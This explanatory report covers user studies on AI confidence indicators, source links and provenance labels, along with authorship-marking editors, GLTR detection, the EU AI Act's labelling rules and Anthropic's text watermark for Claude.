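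A scale from blue to orange would be easier for most colour-blind readers. Designers can also make doubtful text darker, which works in black and white, or give it a dashed underline. Colouring only the low-scoring text largely avoids the problem of telling colours apart, because readers only have to see whether text is shaded. The ratings in Do and colleagues' experiments don't reflect this advantage over full colouring.

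The number of colours should probably depend on how many things a reader might do in response. Nearly all the yellow and red quotes in the climate study were faulty, so a single warning colour might have worked just as well. Google used orange both for contradicted statements and for statements the search couldn't find, which needed separate colours.

Readers can't work out from a shade alone what the software compared or how strict it was. In Do and colleagues' second experiment, most scores were high because a phrase with one wrong detail still closely resembles the correct one. The researchers adjusted the scale to spread those high scores over more colours, so the same score could have a different colour than in the first experiment. A legend should explain such choices. "Similar text found on the web" would have been a more accurate label for Google's green than "fact checking".

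Hovering or clicking can reveal details without crowding the page. One of Mei and colleagues' early participants suggested putting a small marker beside a sentence to open an explanation. Xu and colleagues propose colouring only the citation badges and showing the quote on hover, after a participant complained of "a big wall of text". Most phones have no pointer, so the details must also open with a tap. They should be short, since 8 of the 18 people who tested U-Lens said its explanations contained too much or were repetitive.

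Several early participants wanted to control how much the tool marked. One suggested starting with text whose confidence was below 30 or 40, and another wanted to choose the level. U-Lens has a slider for this, as well as a setting for how well the reader knows the subject. Do and colleagues suggest letting readers hide the marks on accurate terms. A product could combine the two designs by colouring every phrase at first and letting readers switch off the green. Unmarked text would then be ambiguous again, because it might have passed the check or never had one. A grey mark on everything the software couldn't check would distinguish the two cases.

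## How 5,151 people read a confidence label

A legend can explain what a colour stands for, but people may disagree about what its words mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When Should I Trust This?*, using interviews, a survey and a large experiment. Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

### Four meanings of "confident"

In March 2025, the researchers interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI weekly or daily, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects. Some had a label for high or low confidence, some had a percentage, and some expressed confidence in words, such as "reliable sources agree".

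All eight participants wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood "confident" differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that a very confident AI had already checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

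Suppose a chatbot gives an answer containing 20 statements and marks it "85% confident". The label could mean more than one thing, and each meaning would give the reader a reason to act differently.

| What the reader thinks 85% means | What the reader expects | What the reader might do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | A 15% risk that it is wrong | Use it to water a plant, but check it before taking a drug |
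| Share of the answer that is right | Three wrong statements | Look for the three and keep the rest |
| Share that comes from the source | Three statements from somewhere else | Judge the source, then check those three |
| The AI has already checked | Few errors or none | Accept it |

The first two meanings sound similar but imply very different numbers of errors. Assuming errors are independent, an 85% chance that the whole answer contains none means each of its 20 statements is about 99% likely to be right. If each statement is instead 85% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 4%. The last meaning is the most dangerous because the reader takes a warning of a 15% risk as a reason not to check.

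Eight interviews can show that these meanings exist but not how common they are. That remains unknown because participants in the survey and the experiment weren't asked what they thought confidence meant.

Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague, since nothing explained how the software had calculated them. A 17-year-old participant said he would want to see 100% for his own health. He also suggested marking the less certain parts of an answer, which is the idea behind confidence shading.

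Warren and colleagues recommend telling users what a score means and where it comes from. A label such as "about 85 in 100 answers like this are right" would rule out most of the other meanings, but they didn't test one.

### What people want to know and how they check

In May 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month and asked how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident in its answer. For health advice, 79% considered this important. The share was almost as high for legal matters (77%) and financial planning (72%), but lower for everyday questions (59%) and for role-playing and games (42%).

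Nearly everyone said they checked AI answers at least sometimes. Only 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, looking at the AI's sources and reading what other people had said about the topic. Asking the AI for its confidence and comparing several chatbots were among the least common.

The survey suggests that people who want to check an answer mostly look for evidence. They might still pay attention to a confidence value if they saw one. At present they have to think of asking for it, and the number the model then generates may be a poor guide.

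People may also overestimate how often they check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. When users replied to an answer that contained something checkable, they asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. This figure misses anyone who looked it up elsewhere, and it depends on how a language model sorted the replies.

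Uncertain wording made little difference in these conversations. Users were about 10% more likely to ask for evidence instead of carrying on when an answer expressed uncertainty. This is only a correlation, but it is much weaker than one might expect given how many people in the survey said they wanted to know when a model was unsure.

Answers often sounded well sourced without giving a source. About 32% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The collections don't preserve every link that users saw, so the real gap was probably smaller.

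People seldom use references, even when they are on the screen. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were still highly satisfied, even with a chatbot whose references were less accurate.

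### One answer, one indicator

Warren and colleagues ran their experiment in June 2025 with 5,151 American adults, who all used generative AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer, and had to look at it for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating a block's acceleration, or dosing labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure.

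Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers could have done real harm. One advised watering the snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high. The screenshot also had one of these indicators, or none:

- a label for high or low confidence under the answer
- the same information in a separate, more noticeable chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
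- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with confidence expressed in the answer's wording, much like the hedges tested in other experiments.

The researchers paired both right and wrong answers with high and low confidence, so people couldn't use the indicator to tell which answers were right. This let the researchers measure how much the indicator itself affected people's judgment.

Participants rated accuracy on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 "mostly accurate". Answers with high confidence averaged 3.77, and those with low confidence averaged 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made a similarly small difference, as right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63.

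These two effects seem to have added together, since the researchers found no significant interaction between them. If so, a wrong answer marked as confident and a right answer marked as doubtful would both have scored about 3.7. Even if the indicator had marked every right answer as confident and every wrong one as doubtful, the scores of right and wrong answers would have differed by only about 0.3 points.

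#### Differences between the indicators

The choice of indicator mattered even less. Source icons had the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79, compared with 3.66 for percentages and chat bubbles, but none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with plain labels or source icons than with percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Ratings were often no different from those of people who saw no indicator.

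The comparison also favours the plain source icons because they had no low-confidence version. Everyone who saw a confidence indicator saw either a high or a low value, so the average for percentages includes people who saw "30%". The icons' score of 3.79 is almost the same as the 3.77 for high-confidence answers, so they may have no advantage over a high-confidence label.

People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others, whichever indicator they saw. The effect of high or low confidence on accuracy ratings didn't differ significantly between topics, though Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators have less influence on medical questions, where people say they need them most.

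### When a confident answer turns out to be wrong

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked them to rate their trust again. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, to people's overall impression or to their willingness to use the chatbot.

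Trust fell more after high confidence (0.57 points on average, across right and wrong answers) than after low confidence (0.41). Interviewees had expected to react this way. They thought low confidence in a right answer would be confusing but acceptable, while one said that after a confident error he would "probably not use AI again".

Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors reduce trust the most and that cautious indicators may therefore be preferable. The first conclusion needs some care because high confidence had made people's first impressions more favourable, so part of the larger fall may only have cancelled this early advantage. Each person also saw just one answer, so anyone who saw an error had never seen the chatbot get an answer right.

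In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied trust over a longer series of answers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence, and bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right. The questions had invented premises, so participants had to rely on the confidence value. They learned the result after each bet.

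One group saw confidence values that were a useful guide throughout. A second group saw ten answers with useful values, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more with useful values. The five errors had a lasting effect. People in the second group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 in the first group, and were right about the AI 78% of the time, compared with 89%.

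This supports the idea that confident errors damage trust, and it shows that the damage can continue after the errors stop. A single confident error didn't significantly lower people's bets, though, so a chatbot with a good record can probably make one without losing much trust.

The same experiment gives a reason to doubt the advice to make indicators cautious, because showing too little confidence reduced people's earnings almost as much as showing too much. A third group saw five correct answers labelled with only 10% to 40% confidence. They bet more than people who had seen confident errors, but afterwards they earned only 4.2 cents per question. People who had seen confident errors earned 4.0 cents, and those who had seen no misleading values earned 5.2 cents.

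### Sources that people can open

Participants in the screenshot experiment didn't have to decide whether to follow the advice, and the source icons didn't open anything. The experiment therefore measured first impressions. It can't show whether an indicator helps people reject wrong answers or whether they would learn to use it over time.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw an AI answer, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. Half the AI answers were wrong. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

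The first two rows of the table show what people did, and the third follows from them. The last row shows what would happen if people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

| Result | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
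| Correct final answers | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| Correct if the AI were right 90% of the time | 63% | 72% | 69% | 74% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which explains why people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the AI gave no explanation or sources. Adding an explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. When there was no explanation, adding sources made people accept wrong answers less often, by 10 percentage points, and right answers somewhat more often. With a more reliable AI, giving both an explanation and sources would produce the best results, even though people accept more wrong answers that way than with sources alone.

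#### Who opened the sources

People opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had any, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time and accepted the wrong one the other 63%. Those who didn't open a source were correct 24% of the time. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

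People seem much more likely to open the evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants could click to reveal two documents in the same window. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents every time, and only three never opened any.

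In that study, people could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They used 63% of verdicts when the AI's stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low. The verdict's correctness therefore made more than twice as much difference as the stated certainty. In the screenshot experiment, where people had no evidence to read, the two had mattered about equally.

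The tasks differ too much for access to the documents to account for all of this. Everyone could open the documents, so there was no comparison group without evidence, and participants gave up nothing by asking for more research. Real explanations also made people less likely to open all the documents. Of those who saw one, 55% to 57% opened them all, compared with 83% of those who didn't.

The certainty figures in this study measure confidence in yet another sense. The researchers calculated them from entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible verdicts. The windmill verdict, "False", came with a certainty of 31%. On one common scale (one minus the entropy in bits), that corresponds to a probability of about 81% for the model's verdict. A reader who sees only the number can't know this, and could take 31% as the chance that the verdict is right,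 which would mean that the claim was probably true.

A confidence indicator may work best as a reason to open a source. One interviewee said it would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park report a pilot in which six people checked the source for 70% of answers with a hedge and 30% of those without. The result needs repeating with more people.

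#### Contradictions and bad links

A contradiction in an answer can also warn readers, even without a confidence value. Three of the 12 wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used contained contradictions. One, for example, put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally and affected only three questions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

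Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. Such a highlight would be clearer than one marking a low token probability, because the reader could see both statements and work out what was wrong.

The links in this experiment were real and relevant. Bad links are less useful, but Li and Aral found that references raised trust in AI search results just as much when the links were broken or invented. People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the results, while those who saw confidence highlighting clicked less. Warren and colleagues interviewed people, some of whom had followed a chatbot's links to websites that didn't exist. They preferred designs that quoted the relevant passage from the source, so they could compare it with the answer without leaving the conversation.

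## Editors and labels that mark machine-written text

Some editors, labels and laws deal with provenance, meaning who or what wrote a passage. Provenance marking does not show whether the passage is correct, whereas a source helps readers judge that.

The two answers are independent. In this table, a person and a chatbot each write one true and one false sentence about Mount Bartle Frere, which is 1,611 metres high.

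| Writer | Sentence | Provenance mark | Colour after a perfect fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | "The mountain is 1,611 metres high." | None | Green |
| Person | "The mountain is 1,622 metres high." | None | Red |
| Chatbot | "The mountain is 1,611 metres high." | "AI" | Green |
| Chatbot | "The mountain is 1,622 metres high." | "AI" | Red |

A provenance mark is a clue to accuracy only if people and machines make mistakes at different rates. Suppose a document has 50 unmarked sentences by a person, four of them wrong, and 50 marked sentences by a chatbot, six of them wrong. Seeing the mark raises a reader's estimate of the chance of an error from 10% to 12%, which is hardly useful. A reader who checked only the marked sentences would miss four of the ten errors.

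### Rainbow text in iA Writer

The writing app iA Writer marks AI text for the writer's benefit. It has no general detector, so writers mostly declare the source themselves, by pasting a passage as the work of a particular author or by marking it later. The app automates one common case. It recognises a conversation copied from ChatGPT by the "You" before each question and the "ChatGPT" before each answer, and offers to mark the text.

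When the writer types over a marked passage, the new words appear as the writer's own and the rest stays marked. Someone who edits the text in another program can paste the new version back and name its author. The app then compares the two versions and credits the changes to the named author.

iA first showed AI text in dim grey. After two years, it switched to a rainbow gradient because the grey was "too quiet" and easy to overlook, and gave no hint of its purpose. Grey usually suggests that text matters less, but iA wanted people to notice the borrowed words and rewrite them. It chose a rainbow because AI products already use one. Dim text now marks reference material, such as a contract template. The new colours are harder to miss, but iA offers no evidence that they make people rewrite more.

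A writer can rephrase a chatbot's passage without correcting its errors. If the chatbot wrongly dates the film *Dreamgirls* to 2008 and the writer rephrases everything except the date, most of the colour that marks machine-written text disappears, but the error remains. Retyping the passage word for word would presumably also remove the colour.

Readers of the finished text normally don't see the author information. According to iA's support page *Authorship*, the app removes it when exporting a document to PDF, Word or a web page. Readers receive it only if the writer shares the original file, which stores it in a block at the end.

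### Orange and green in HaLLMark

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Mashiat and colleagues, 2024) describes a research editor that records more automatically. Writers prompt OpenAI's GPT-4 in a panel beside their text. When they paste in part of a reply, the editor colours it orange to mark it as AI-written and links it to the prompt. Words they later change lose the colour. A pie chart shows how much of the text is still the AI's.

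Green marks text that the AI influenced, such as a rewritten passage that still follows the AI's idea. Writers have to apply green themselves. Hoque and colleagues tried to detect such passages automatically, by measuring similarity to the AI's replies and by using OpenAI's AI-text detector, but rejected both methods as too unreliable.

Thirteen published creative writers tested HaLLMark. Each spent 20 minutes on a short story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another in a plain editor, with GPT-4 available in both.

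| Average | Plain editor | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the story written by the AI | 13.66% | 3.48% |
| Share marked as influenced by the AI | – | 2.99% |
| Prompts asking for new text | 5.66 | 6.29 |
| Prompts asking for edits | 2.65 | 2.86 |
| Comfort with publishing under their own name (out of 7) | 3.39 | 4.92 |
| Usefulness for showing others how they used AI (out of 7) | 3.14 | 6.31 |

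Writers asked the AI for text about as often in both editors but left much less of it unchanged in HaLLMark. The colours and pie chart therefore seem to have affected how they used the replies. One participant said the highlighting "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

The fall in AI text is large for a small study, but it doesn't show how much the writers contributed. Any phrase they reworded counted as their own, even if the idea was GPT-4's, and the plain editor couldn't mark that influence. The researchers had also asked participants to read the US Copyright Office's policy on AI-assisted writing beforehand, which may have made them want to keep the orange share low. The researchers didn't check the stories for mistakes. Hoque and colleagues chose fiction partly because invented facts matter less there, so we don't know whether the colours would prompt writers of factual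 text to check it.

Unlike iA Writer, HaLLMark lets writers copy text with its colours and send it to readers. The researchers also suggest giving publishers a link to the marked document. Most participants liked HaLLMark for this purpose, but one feared that readers would "nitpick" the writing if they could see everything.

Other editors remove the mark as soon as the writer accepts the text. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested an editor that shows each suggestion in grey and turns it black on acceptance. The 176 participants rated their ownership of a proposal and a cover letter written with this help 0.85 to 1 point lower, out of 7, than their ownership of an email written without it. The study did not test whether lasting colours would change this. The kind of text also varied with the kind of help, which makes the cause of the drop harder to identify.

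### Predictable words as a sign of a machine

In 2019, Sebastian Gehrmann, Hendrik Strobelt and Alexander Rush released GLTR, a tool that helped readers judge whether unmarked text was machine-written. It ran the text through a language model such as GPT-2 and coloured each word by its rank among the model's predicted next words: green for the top ten, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. In a test with students, the colours raised the share of texts they classified correctly from 54%, hardly better than guessing, to 72%.

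GLTR worked because text-generating programs at the time often drew only from the most probable words, for example the top 40, to keep the text coherent. Text produced this way was almost entirely green and yellow when the same model ranked it. People choose unexpected words more often, to say something particular or avoid a cliché, so their writing had more red and purple.

Confidence shading can use the same word probabilities as GLTR to support a different conclusion. In GLTR, predictable words suggest machine writing because machines produced them more often than people did. Confidence shading makes the same words look reliable, in the hope that a model is more often right when it gives a word a high probability. A sentence can be both machine-written and reliable, but predictable words don't prove either. A person's "Thank you for your email" looks machine-written in GLTR, and a popular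 myth looks reliable in confidence shading if the model gives high probability to its words.

The two displays can also give the same word conflicting colours, because GLTR uses ranks and most confidence shading uses probabilities. In Berry's example, the word "concerning" had a probability of only 12% but ranked fourth. GLTR would colour it green if it used the same model, while Berry's tool would give it a strong warning colour. Someone used to green meaning reliable and red meaning unreliable could easily misread GLTR, where a page full of green suggests that a machine wrote the text.

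Ranking words by how predictable they are is now a weaker test for machine-written text. The reader rarely has access to the model that wrote the text, and another model may rank the words differently. Users can make the text less predictable by asking a chatbot for an unusual style or by editing the result. Formulaic human writing, such as a contract, also looks predictable. Newer detectors also look for habits of phrasing, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives frequent use of "quietly" as an example.

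In June 2026, European experts judged in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) that detection without a built-in mark was not yet mature enough to meet the EU's legal standard. That standard is demanding because it covers both reliability and resistance to changes in the text. The code allows companies to offer such detectors as an extra and to restrict the results to verified experts. A detector that falls short of the standard may still be a useful reason to look more closely at a text, but a poor basis for accusing a student of cheating.

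### What an "AI-generated" label changes

With a visible label, readers don't have to guess whether a machine wrote the text. Like "Early Draft", a label leaves the wording unchanged. Two large experiments published in 2025 found that labels had small effects on readers.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. About half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's average accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy by 0.096 points out of four, but had no significant effect on support for it or on concern about misinformation.

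The label lowered accuracy ratings by roughly 0.08 points among participants who had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI, and by roughly 0.24 points among the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the effect came from unfamiliarity with generative AI. If so, the effect may have shrunk since they ran the survey in mid-2024, when only 58% of the British public had heard of ChatGPT.

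In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion by asking people about a policy before and after they read a message in favour of it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each rated their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but they were credited to an expert AI model, credited to a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

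The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose by about the same amount with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.11 points). Given the margin of error, the label could have weakened the messages by at most 1.7 points, less than a fifth of their effect. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the small difference wasn't because they ignored it. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people found the message or whether they would share it. The word "expert" in the label may have helped the AI's reputation, though, so a plain "AI-generated" label could have a slightly larger effect.

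Neither experiment compared true text with false text, so neither could show whether a label helps readers tell the two apart. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites an experiment that used both true and false headlines. Readers thought labelled headlines were less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. A label of this kind reduces overreliance on false text but increases underreliance on true text. The same review describes a study in which readers trusted labelled news articles less even though they rated them as accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced this loss of trust.

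Labels can also harm people who use AI openly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. *Unspectacular Feed* adds that this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Writers who have a choice therefore have a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

There is less evidence on whether labels make people check. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which readers of news articles looked at sources more often when a detailed notice explained how the publisher had used AI and who was responsible. They also trusted the articles less and were less willing to subscribe, even though they had said they preferred detailed notices. A short label may not have the same effect. In a study by Hazra and colleagues, editors did not change more of an abstract when they were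 told that an AI had written it.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, marking machine-written text is now partly a legal duty. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has one rule for companies that provide AI systems and another for organisations that publish text made with them.

| | Companies that provide AI systems | Organisations that publish AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Text covered | Text their systems generate or manipulate | Text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest |
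| Duty | Mark it in a form that software can detect | Disclose that an AI generated or manipulated it |
| Can readers see the mark? | No, they need a detector | Yes |
| Main exception | Standard editing, such as correcting spelling | Text that a person has reviewed, or that is under editorial control, if someone holds editorial responsibility |

The duty to disclose also doesn't apply where the law authorises the use of AI to detect or prosecute crimes. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, says the rules apply from 2 August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December for systems already on the market. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) expl
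ain the scope of the rules, and a Commission press release gives spelling and grammar correction as an example of exempt editing.

The code of practice turns these general duties into specific ones. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission has confirmed that companies can use it to show they comply with the law. Companies that don't sign must prove that their own measures are adequate. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed. Signatories to the part for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026).

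Under the code of practice, providers must put an imperceptible watermark in ordinary text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Shorter text is exempt because it leaves too little room for a reliable mark. If the text is in a file that can hold extra data, the provider must also attach a signed record of its origin. Providers must offer free detectors. For now, they may restrict the detector for ordinary text to experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because its results are less reliable.

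The visible label must contain the letters "AI" and appear where readers will notice it, for example near the headline. Publishers may label only the part that an AI wrote. The EU offers free icons, including one for generated and one for modified content, after user tests showed that people understood an icon better when it included a word like "generated" or "modified". The code's drafters state that the label is meant to inform people about a text's origin, not its trustworthiness.

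The exception for reviewed text is wide. A newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-written article if an editor checks it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. This makes some sense if the editor finds the errors. But Atlassian's reviewers missed more flaws when an AI had polished the text, and a careless review would leave readers with uncorrected errors and no label.

### Claude's invisible watermark

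On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the AI Act. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose between suitable words. It adds no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens.

After "The weather today was cold and", for example, a model might continue with either "overcast" or "grey". Normally, it uses a random number to choose. With the watermark, that number comes from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can test whether the words match the key.

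Longer passages give stronger evidence that Claude wrote them. Suppose, for simplicity, that every choice is between two equally good words and Claude always takes the one the key selects. A person without the key would pick the same word half the time. The chance of matching all five choices in a short passage by luck is 1 in 32, but for 20 choices it is about 1 in a million. If someone replaces half of those 20 words at random, about 15 will still match, and a person would match at least 15 by luck about 2% of the time. Editing therefore weakens the evidence, and a complete rewrite removes it.

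The watermark depends on free choices of wording, which also make token probability a poor guide to errors. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so that word cannot carry the watermark. Names, dates and figures will often carry little or none of it, although readers most need to check these details.

A detected watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. An article written by a person will also carry the watermark if Claude translates it, because Claude chose every word of the translation. Simple proofreading may leave too few changes to detect. A missing watermark proves little, since another company's model would use a different key. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was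 concentrating on marks for images and audio rather than text.

Anthropic has since extended the watermark to many older models. In early December, its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed models from Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3, with a warning that the mark may be unreliable in six of the older ones if developers change certain settings. Ordinary readers can't see the watermark and, for now, can't test for it. The detector was still in private preview at the time, open to groups such as regulators, the media and researchers, and to some companies that need it to comply with the law.
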